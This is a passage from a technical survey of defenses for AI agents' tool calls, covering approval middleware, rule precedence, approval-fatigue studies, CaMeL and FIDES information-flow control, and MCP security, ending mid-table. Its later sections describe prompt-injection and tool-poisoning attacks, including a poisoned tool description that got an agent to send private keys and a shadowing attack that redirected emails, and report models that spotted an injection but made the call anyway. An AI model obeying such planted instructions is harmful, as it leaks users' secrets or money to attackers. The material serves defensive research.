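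Some developers put their policy check in a LangChain callback. According to LangChain's reference page *raise_error*, callbacks do not pass their errors on by default, so a check that refuses a call by raising an error may not stop it. Epic28, a security vendor, found that its own product lost a denial this way.

A tool guardrail in OpenAI's Agents SDK can reject a call with a message or halt the run. *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, documentation from another vendor, Arcjet, warns that an error raised inside a guardrail may halt the run or be suppressed by the SDK's error handling. To block a call, Arcjet's own check always returns an explicit rejection instead of raising an error. Tool guardrails cover only function tools, so OpenAI-hosted tools and handoffs to other agents need a different control.

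LangChain's approval middleware can run a call that a person rejected. A developer can supply a test that decides whether a call must pause for approval, and the middleware runs this test again when the agent resumes. Suppose a shop requires approval once the day's refunds exceed $1,000. A large refund pauses at 11 p.m., and the manager rejects it the next morning, after the daily total has reset to zero. The test no longer requires approval, so the middleware ignores the rejection and the refund runs. LangChain documents this behavior and tells developers that the test must return the same result both times. A test that uses only the call's arguments avoids the problem.

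After refusing a tool call, a framework can end the run or let the agent continue. OpenAI's separate Guardrails package blocks the call by default and lets the agent explain the problem to the user, but it can be set to halt the run instead. Letting the agent continue does little harm when the check is a fixed comparison, such as ScopeGate's, because retrying the call gives the same result. It is riskier when a model does the checking, because the model might approve a reworded call.

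*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a separate server to decide whether a tool call may run. A client sends the server details of each call and enforces the reply. The server can apply fixed rules, ask a language model or wait for a person to decide. Connecting an existing agent takes about ten lines of code, and adapters exist for LangChain, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

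AgentGuard's rules can refer to the history of the session, which ScopeGate's published stages do not cover. The shop could use this to stop a fifth refund to the same customer even if each refund is small. Luo and colleagues report no attack tests, and they do not say whether the client lets calls through when it cannot reach the server. This behavior matters more for a networked check than for code inside the application. If the client lets calls through, anyone who can disrupt the server can switch off the policy, but if it blocks them, an outage stops every agent that depends on the server.

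### Which rule wins

Real agents get permissions from several sources at once. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to foreign cards, a manager once clicked "always allow" for refunds, and the agent is running in a mode that skips approval prompts. These settings conflict when the agent tries to refund a foreign card.

Joshi requires the harness to check prohibitions first. No later layer may turn a refusal into permission or skip an approval prompt that a rule requires. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar order, in which deny rules come first, then allow rules, and any call that matches neither goes to a person. A forgotten rule therefore results in an extra approval prompt.

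The order of checks is easy to get wrong in code. Joshi's list of failures includes an old "always allow" that overrides a newer prohibition, an extension whose approval overrides a deny rule, and a model that writes "already approved" in the description of its own call. Crewroom itself fails the requirement to put refusals first, although its later layers passed tests checking that they could not overturn a refusal.

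Joshi also restricts who can widen permissions. A coding agent often reads settings from the project folder, and a stranger may have written them. Under Joshi's rule, prohibitions in these settings apply immediately, but permissions apply only after the user marks the folder as trusted. Doing so activates all of the folder's allow rules, so the decision deserves more care than most users are likely to give it.

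Even the most permissive mode, which runs tool calls without asking the user, should keep the sandbox and block the calls that are never allowed. In the harnesses Joshi tested that had such a mode, turning off approval prompts also turned off the sandbox, so one click let any injected instruction run with the user's full permissions.

### Asking a person

When the rules don't decide whether a call may run, the harness asks a person to approve it. This helps only if the call has no effect until the person approves it. The content of the request also matters, because a model that has followed a hostile email may describe a $900 refund as a routine correction. Joshi therefore has the harness show its own warning first, in a separate labeled row, with the model's description below it. The harness should also show hidden characters as visible codes, because they can disguise what a command does.

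The harness must also match each answer to the right request. If it keeps only one "current request", a click can approve a request that arrived a moment earlier and that the person never saw. Joshi recommends giving each request an identifier and having the harness refuse any answer whose identifier is unknown or already used. By default, LangChain's middleware still batches calls and requires the reviewer's decisions to be in the same order. If an application reverses two decisions, it could approve the $900 refund that the reviewer rejected and reject the $30 one that the reviewer approved. For new agents, LangChain now recommends a newer mode that matches each decision by identifier, and it plans to make that mode the default.

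An unanswered approval request can wait indefinitely or be refused automatically after a time limit. Joshi does not let the harness answer for the person, even to refuse, and accepts that the run may stall. Four of the five harnesses for which Joshi noted this choice also wait indefinitely. A single reminder reduces the delay. On a phone, Joshi would allow one-tap approval only for requests that the harness has not flagged, and from a notification on a locked screen the person could only refuse.

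People soon tire of answering the same question, so most harnesses offer a standing grant, usually labeled "always allow". It can cover one exact command, every command that begins the same way, or a whole tool. In OpenAI's SDK, an ordinary approval applies to one call identifier, while the `always_approve` option also lets future calls run. If a clerk used that option on a $30 refund, a later $900 refund could go through without a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that standing grants in general reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

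Joshi's rules limit this damage. The harness shows what a grant covers before saving it, and stores grants in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode. A grant to run a command outside the sandbox applies only to the byte-for-byte identical command. Crewroom passed its tests of these rules. The rules would not make a tool-wide grant safe for refunds, because the danger there is in the amount. The shop needs a grant with a value limit, which is again a form of per-call authorization.

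The wording of a refusal affects what the model does next. A bare "denied" can lead the model to retry or look for another route. In Joshi's harness, the refusal message identifies the person or rule that blocked the action and states that the action did not happen. Joshi's catalogue lists as an open question whether this discourages models from trying the same action written another way.

### When nobody is watching

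An email that arrives at 3 a.m. can start a run when no one is there to answer an approval request. If the harness then runs in its most permissive mode, an attacker who sends such an email faces the fewest restrictions on tool calls, with no one reviewing them.

Joshi decides separately for each run whether someone is present. A run counts as watched only if a message that started it is marked as sent by a person. In an unwatched run, Joshi immediately refuses any call that would need approval and explains that nobody is there. The shop could still let the agent issue refunds at night under a fixed rule, such as one allowing refunds of up to $50 that match the order's price. Everything else would stay in the queue until morning.

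The common mistake is to mark the whole conversation as supervised. One message from the manager in the afternoon then makes every later run look supervised, including one that an automatic reminder starts hours afterward. Scheduled runs also should not be able to change settings, because a planted instruction could then add its own allow rule for the next run. The drawback of Joshi's approach is that developers have to work out in advance which actions an overnight job may need.

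### What people do with permission requests

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for an agent. Twelve reduced the user's effort, eleven used formally defined rules and twelve enforced permissions with deterministic code, but none fully achieved all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Michael and Roesner think a system that meets all three aims is feasible, since several already meet two.

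They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Users mostly faced either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had selected "Needs approval". Users could not revoke Claude Cowork's access to a folder from within the app, and reopening an old session restored its permissions. Codex was clearer, with an automatic reviewer that stayed off until the user enabled it, but the setting applied to every tool in the session. These products are closed and change quickly, so the findings describe what users could observe at the time.

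Frequent prompts are risky because people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Incident reports cannot show how often approval works, because people don't report deletions that a prompt prevented.

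Yan's study compared three ways of supervising an agent. The participants, 113 people from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began.

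| Design | Average prompts | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who answered the most prompts approved the least overreach, although fatigue alone would predict the opposite. But 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Participants in the third group also decided little in advance, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

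Part of that group's high approval rate could be a selection effect, since members who chose "never" for private data did not see those prompts and so could not refuse them. This does not explain the whole gap, because the group also blocked less overreach overall. Recruitment for the group continued after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less certain. The lowest approval rate may be the most worrying, because people who considered every action individually still approved two-fifths of the overreach. Excluding a harmless call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed, reduces that to about a third.

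A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A system that learns its permissions from past approvals could start to automatically allow the kinds of tool calls that a user approved only because they were tired.

Better information in the prompt should help, although Yan's participants read plain descriptions and still approved a good deal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on one line. Even a complete description of the call may not be enough, because the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. OpenAI's sample code asks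 the user to approve a tool's name and its arguments. For the shop, that prompt would show order 4417 and an amount of 900, but the clerk also needs to see the order database's record of one mug at $30.

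## Restricting tool calls by where their data came from

Suppose the shop's manager asks the agent to email today's delivery addresses to the courier. A stranger has sent the shop a message claiming that the courier has a new email address, and the agent calls `send_email` with that address. The call is wrong only because a stranger chose the recipient. The agent is allowed to use this tool, the address is well formed, and the shop can't list every acceptable recipient because it writes to new customers each day.

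Checks like ScopeGate inspect an argument's value. To stop this call, a framework must also track where the value came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results as variables. The privileged model never receives those results.

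Say the manager asks the agent to refund the sender of the next email if an item arrived damaged. The privileged model could write this program, in which `ask_reader` puts a question to the quarantined model and fixes the type of the answer:

```
email   = read_email()
order   = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", email, int)
damaged = ask_reader("Did the item arrive damaged?", email, bool)
record  = look_up_order(order)
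if damaged:
    issue_refund(order, record.price)
```

The program is complete before the interpreter fetches the email, so the hostile paragraph reaches only the quarantined model. There it can change the order number or turn a "no" into a "yes", but it cannot add a tool call. It also cannot set the refund to $900, because the program takes the amount from the order record.

The privileged model might instead have written a program that extracts the refund amount from the customer's email. The calls would still run as planned, but the amount would be 900. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value, called its capabilities, which lists the value's sources and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values each result depends on. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that takes the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny".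 The shop's policy could deny any refund whose amount came from an email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control-flow integrity for the guarantee that outside text cannot add calls to the plan. A single CaMeL agent has this guarantee even without policies, but protecting the arguments of those calls requires policies that somebody has to write.

### FIDES

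FIDES comes from Microsoft researchers, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes it in full. It keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time, and adds two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be "public" or "secret", or a list of the people who may read the data.

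When a model or tool produces something from several inputs, the result takes the strictest combination of their labels. Costa and colleagues write this operation as ⊔:

```
integrity:         T ⊔ U = U
confidentiality:   {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}
```

Data derived from any untrusted input is itself untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread mail, which includes sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who is not yet allowed to see those figures. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it cannot send Marco a reply without asking.

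FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential call, such as a payment, runs only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. Formally, the rule is ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T, where ℓ is the decision's label and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the arguments' labels. A separate rule for calls that send data out can require every recipient to be on the data's list of readers. Developers can also set rules for single arguments. For `send_email`, they could require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body. The recipient requirement would stop the agent from sending the delivery addresses to the stranger.

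The hard part is labeling what the model writes, because nobody can reliably tell which part of its input influenced a reply. FIDES therefore gives the reply the combined label of everything in the conversation. With this rule alone, a single untrusted email would make every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents.

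The model can also open the variable and read the text, but the rest of the run then becomes untrusted. CaMeL doesn't allow this. When the planning model needs only a small fact, FIDES adds the answer's type to its label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act after reading it.

### The refund email under FIDES

Here is the integrity label at each step when the honest customer writes about her mug:

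| Step | Result | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | The task | Trusted |
| `read_email` | The email, stored in a variable | Untrusted |
| Quarantined model: did the item arrive damaged? | Yes | Untrusted, but only one bit |
| Quarantined model: which order? | 4417 | Untrusted |
| `look_up_order` with that number | $30 | Untrusted |
| `issue_refund` with that order and price | Refused | |

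The price comes from the shop's own database, but it also carries the email's label, because a tool's result inherits the labels of the tool's arguments and the email supplied the order number. The strict rule therefore blocks the legitimate $30 refund as well as the $900 one.

The shop has to relax the rule. It could send every refund to a clerk, but that would give up most of the automation. Or it could keep the rule strict for the amount and relax it only for the order number.

 

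To do that, it declares the order database a trusted source, so that the price is trusted whichever order the email names. The policy then requires a trusted amount but allows an untrusted order number, and ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the sender. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. Under these rules the $30 refund goes through, and the $900 refund fails because its amount came from the email. A customer who falsely claims that a mug broke can still get a refund, because a label records only where a claim came from, not whether it is true.

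### Six patterns and their costs

An application with a narrow job may need only simpler defenses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

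| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results | The agent cannot react to results, and developers must build every action in advance |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading outside data | The plan cannot change, and outside text can still alter arguments |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not split into separate documents |
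| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text, and the planning model handles the results by name | The planning model cannot read the text, and an attacker can still tamper with drafts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The program must provide for every case in advance |
| Context-minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that would have helped the answer |

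The right choice depends on how much the agent's job relies on outside text. For a personal email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that untrusted data should affect which actions the agent takes, so a fixed plan barely limits its usefulness. The shop's agent is a harder case because its whole job is to act on what strangers write.

Even a good fit leaves some attacks open. If the email assistant uses a quarantined model to draft a reply, a hostile email can still make that model hide sensitive data in the draft with invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for limited tasks instead.

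### Measured security and task completion

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were off and none when they were on. These are counts after a manual review, needed because AgentDojo had scored some attacks as successful even though the policy had blocked the tool call.

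The zero result is good evidence that the enforcement code works, but weaker evidence about real deployments, where someone has to decide in advance which data to distrust. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels in this test were certain to match the attacks.

The protection cost a good deal of useful work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

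| Tasks | No protection | Label checks alone | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered much of the loss except in travel, where the policies allowed most calls anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled them better and raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

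Peters-Gill and colleagues reported newer figures for CaMeL in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, ran CaMeL on each agent, and made 949 attack attempts per model and setting. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1, and from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had put untrusted text into its instructions to another. The researchers set no data-flow policies, so the results show what the fixed plan achieves without checks on arguments.

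Attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 1.5% of the time without CaMeL and never with it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn developers against concluding that such models make CaMeL unnecessary. The benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the defense, and in large-scale tests, adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code for tool results it has never seen. The researchers had to add the exact format of each tool's output to its description, and any developer who adopts CaMeL would have to do the same.

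### Successors in 2026

FIDES does not show the planning model its policies, so the model may open an email unnecessarily and then have its later calls blocked. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA puts the policies in the tool descriptions and requires the model to justify opening a variable before it does so.

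PRUDENTIA also adds endorsement, which lets the user declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential call. The user would normally have to approve all ten calls, but if they endorse the email, the agent can make them without asking again.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks with no human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential call. With o4-mini and a person available, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 in total) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). These counts assume the person approves every request.

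That assumption matters because a single endorsement covers so much. A clerk who endorses the hostile refund email also endorses its hidden instructions, and the integrity rule no longer blocks the tool calls that follow from them. Yan's participants let much of the overreach through even when they considered one action at a time, and a prompt that covers a whole email needs more scrutiny than any of the ten prompts it replaces.

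Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on web browsing. Planted text diverted an unprotected agent from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the tasks were only to comment on a post or upvote it, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text, so this was the easiest case for the design.

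CaMeLoT checks a program before any of it runs, whereas CaMeL detects a forbidden call only on reaching it, perhaps after an hour of work. CaMeLoT translates the program into a set of states and uses a model checker to examine every possible path through them. The shop could require that every refund follow an order look-up, or that every complaint eventually get a reply. CaMeL's own policies cannot naturally express the second requirement because they check one call at a time. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of it to the privileged model, which can rewrite the program. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs, and rules that depend on actual values can be checked only when the program runs.

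### What frameworks ship

Microsoft Agent Framework now includes FIDES. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES is an experimental feature of the core package from version 1.3.0 onward, and developers have to switch it on. When it launched in May, it worked only in Python.

A developer at the shop would mark `issue_refund` as `accepts_untrusted: False`. If the model has read an untrusted email, the framework then blocks the refund or, if the developer prefers, asks a person to approve it. By default, the framework also hides untrusted tool results in variables. The setting applies to the whole tool, so it cannot by itself express the shop's rule that the amount must be trusted but the order number may be untrusted.

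Developers should set the defaults themselves, because Microsoft's descriptions of them conflict. The announcement says the framework treats a tool without a label as trusted, while Microsoft's documentation says it treats that tool's output as untrusted. If the announcement is right and a developer forgets to label `read_email`, the framework would treat the hostile paragraph as the shop's own data. Tools that take actions also need explicit settings. In Microsoft's walkthrough, an agent that has read a hostile bug report can still open a file of secrets, and the framework intervenes only when the agent tries to publish them.

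GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for the same labels, but only for selected tools. Developers using LangChain's middleware or OpenAI's guardrails have to build their own tracking if they want to check where a call's arguments came from.

### Who writes the policies

The guarantees hold only if the policies are right. *SPA* (2026), which presents a related design for long-running agents, notes that CaMeL's policies can express more than simple labels can, but that its security then depends on many separately written rules being correct and complete. Writing these policies can also take a lot of work. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of one set of tests because each group of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies.

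It is not yet safe to rely on language models to write these policies. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that when a model wrote policies in a single attempt, 62.5% of those meant to deny an action did so incorrectly, and 60% of those meant to depend on who owned a record left that condition out. In the shop, that omission would let one customer trigger a refund on another's order. Faulty policies can compile without warning, so a developer would have to read or test them to find the error.

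*Environment Steering* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, in which people corrected a model's policies for ten tasks and used some of them as examples for the rest. The paper says some rules will probably still be too strict and others too loose.

FIDES needs fewer rules. Kolluri and colleagues argue that its two basic policies, one for consequential actions and one for outgoing data, are enough in most practical cases. This is plausible for sending messages, but the refund needed an exception, and a mistake in that exception would cost money.

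### Tasks that change with what the agent reads

An agent can plan from the request alone only if the request is detailed enough, and "Deal with the next message", the task the shop's agent started with, is not. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, on which nearly all existing defenses did badly. AutoDojo reports that, with every model tested, CaMeL let no attacks succeed on this benchmark but also completed no tasks. AutoDojo classes only 18 of the benchmark's 60 tasks as fully specified.

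FIDES and PRUDENTIA can handle some of these tasks by opening variables or asking the user. *Agent libOS* (2026) goes further by not requiring a trusted plan. It controls which data the agent may send out and to whom, but untrusted text can still redirect the agent.

Better models reduce the losses caused by poor planning, as o1 did for FIDES, but the policy causes other losses by design. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If a stranger could have written the file, a system that completes the task is also vulnerable to malicious instructions in it, so somebody has to vouch for the file or approve the payment.

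### Channels the labels don't cover

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but information can also escape through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose a program reads a customer's file and sends one of two standard letters, depending on whether the customer is in debt. Neither letter contains anything from the file, but anyone who learns which one was sent can tell whether the customer is in debt. FIDES does not prevent such leaks, or leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues chose this limit deliberately, because preventing these leaks would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

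CaMeL has a similar gap. Outside text can't add a branch to the program, but it can determine which existing branch runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticizes the choice of Python, because errors can change the course of a Python program, and recommends a purpose-built language with the labels in its type system. Dehghantanha adds that several individually permitted data flows may together do something the policy was meant to prevent.

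The risk from this leak depends on what the agent can read and how often an outsider can make it run. Leaking one yes-or-no answer per email is a small risk for a shop that sells mugs, but a larger one for an agent whose plans depend on confidential records, because an attacker can get more answers by sending more emails.

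## Connecting to tools run by other parties

The shop wrote its own tools, so it knows what each one does and how it is described. If the shop also wants the agent to track parcels, it can connect the agent to a tool that its courier already runs. The courier then writes some of the text that the shop's model receives, and the shop cannot inspect the tool's code.

Frameworks usually connect to tools run by other parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. In July 2026, the MCP project reported that its main software development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

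### From listing to result

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an agent's framework that talks to it. A local server runs on the same machine as the agent, while a remote server answers web requests. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the exchange between them:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and argument schema of each tool.
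2. The framework passes these to the model along with the shop's own tools.
3. If the model calls one of the server's tools, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the framework adds to the conversation. If the tool failed, the result says so, and the model can correct its call.

The courier's entry in the list might look like this:

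```
{"name": "track_parcel",
 "description": "Returns the delivery status of a parcel",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"parcel": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["parcel"]}}
```

A server can also add annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

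A server's list of tools may change over time. The server can announce a change, but only to clients that have subscribed to these announcements.

### Who may call a tool

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Remote servers that use it should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. According to *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client's first request has no access token, so the server refuses it and directs the client to an authorization server. The user logs in there and approves the access. The client then receives a token and sends it with every request.

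Each token is valid for one MCP server. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. Without this check, a courier's server could take the token that a shop sends it and use it on the shop's payment server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding a client's token to another service.

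Tokens can also carry scopes, which limit what the client may do. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server names the missing scope and the client can ask the user to approve it. Local servers take their credentials from the environment they run in instead of using this system.

The rule that clients must name the intended server dates from Model Context Protocol (2025). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what the July 2026 revision added:

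- **No sessions.** Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to send back later. On a server without logins, anyone who obtains that identifier can use the basket.
- **Tool names in web headers.** A company's gateway can block a tool by name without reading the whole message.
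- **Stricter logins.** When the authorization server identifies itself in its reply, the client must check that it is the expected one. This stops a malicious authorization server from collecting login codes that an honest one issued. Clients also may not reuse credentials with a different authorization server.

These changes help establish who is calling and with what permission, but none ties a tool's description to the version a user approved. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) had pointed out in April that MCP has no way to do this, so a server that passes an audit can behave differently later.

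### Poisoned descriptions

On April 1, 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could exploit this trust in descriptions. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) presents a tool described as adding two numbers. The description also contained instructions for the model to read a private login key and a file of credentials for other servers, and to pass both along in a spare argument. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key.

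Invariant Labs called this tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection that works earlier than the hostile refund email. *MCPTox* (2025) explains that a poisoned description reaches the model before any tool has run. A fence around tool results therefore does not cover it. CaMeL is also exposed, because its planning model has to read tool descriptions to write its program.

A tool's description can also change after the user approves it, which Invariant Labs called a rug pull. The shop might review the description of `track_parcel` in March and find one harmless sentence, then receive a poisoned version in June.

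A malicious tool can do harm without running, in an attack called shadowing. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another fake tool for adding numbers. The fake tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails to that address, even though the user had named a different recipient. In the shop's case, a log of calls to the courier's server would show nothing unusual, because the harmful call goes to the shop's own email tool.

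### How often models follow them

MCPTox tested this on a larger scale in 2025. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), it used 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers and 353 tools, and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. Its highest attack success rate was 72.8%, but this counts calls the model attempted, whether or not they ran.

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) connected each agent to an honest server and a malicious one, gave it a harmless task, and planted a secret in its files. They tested 18 models in 12 configurations against 45 attacks. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the trials that produced a verdict. Success usually meant that the framework dispatched a call serving the attacker's goal.

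| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| AG2, a community fork of AutoGen | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% |
| Google ADK | 23.4% |
| LlamaIndex | 24.1% |
| LangChain | 24.2% |
| OpenAI's API with no framework | 25.3% |
| CrewAI | 26.1% |
| smolagents, in which the model writes code to call tools | 34.4% |

Most of the frameworks did about as well as having no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code and found that none of them checks descriptions for hostile content. The two lowest rates are side effects of other design choices. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call the model requested, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating it as a hardened framework.

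The choice of model made a much larger difference. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% of the time against Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's models improved from one generation to the next, but the success rate against Mistral Large rose from 21.6% in version 2 to 43.7% in version 3. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but made the call anyway.

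The secret itself reached the attacker's test server in only 255 trials, or 2.8%. That figure understates the danger, because in about half of the successful trials the model sent its call to a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but passed nothing on. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. The attacks also came from published techniques, and some models may have seen similar attacks in training, so a low rate does not show that a model would resist a new one.

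Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organizations, which rejected all of them. LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that AutoGen's documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. No framework in the study judges whether a description is honest, which is reasonable for a library. The frameworks also don't check whether a description has changed since the user approved it, though they could do so without judging its honesty.

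### How common unsafe servers are

Openly poisoned descriptions seem to be rare. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched four public registries and found 1 to 9 servers with suspicious tool descriptions in each. Some of these descriptions were probably innocent, such as one with an instruction for the model to use a second tool after an email tool. Ordinary vulnerabilities were much more common, affecting 148 to 377 servers in each registry.

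*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers on the public internet in July 2026. Of 640 confirmed servers, Padilla could test 414, and 91.8% of those did not use OAuth. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Across the confirmed servers, 687 tools let a caller run shell commands without access control. Many of the servers may have been experiments, since about 42% of those found in one scan had disappeared three days later.

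An earlier scan of 7,973 remote servers, cited by Shaikh and Montaruli, found that 40.55% had no authentication. The two figures measure different things because a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. Some servers, such as one for a public weather tool, may not need a password or key.

Servers that do use OAuth often implement it incorrectly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 such servers and found at least one authentication flaw in each. For the shop, an honest courier with a badly secured server is a more likely problem than a malicious courier. An attacker who breaks into that server can rewrite its descriptions.

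### Tools that a web page registers

WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. A shopping site might register `apply_coupon` and `checkout`, so the agent doesn't have to find the right buttons. But pages load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and these scripts can register tools too.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker controls one of those scripts. The script can replace a real tool with a false one of the same name, or add a new tool whose description presents it as a required step. The paper tests both attacks with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including a checkout and a driver update. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker.

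| Attack | Success rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
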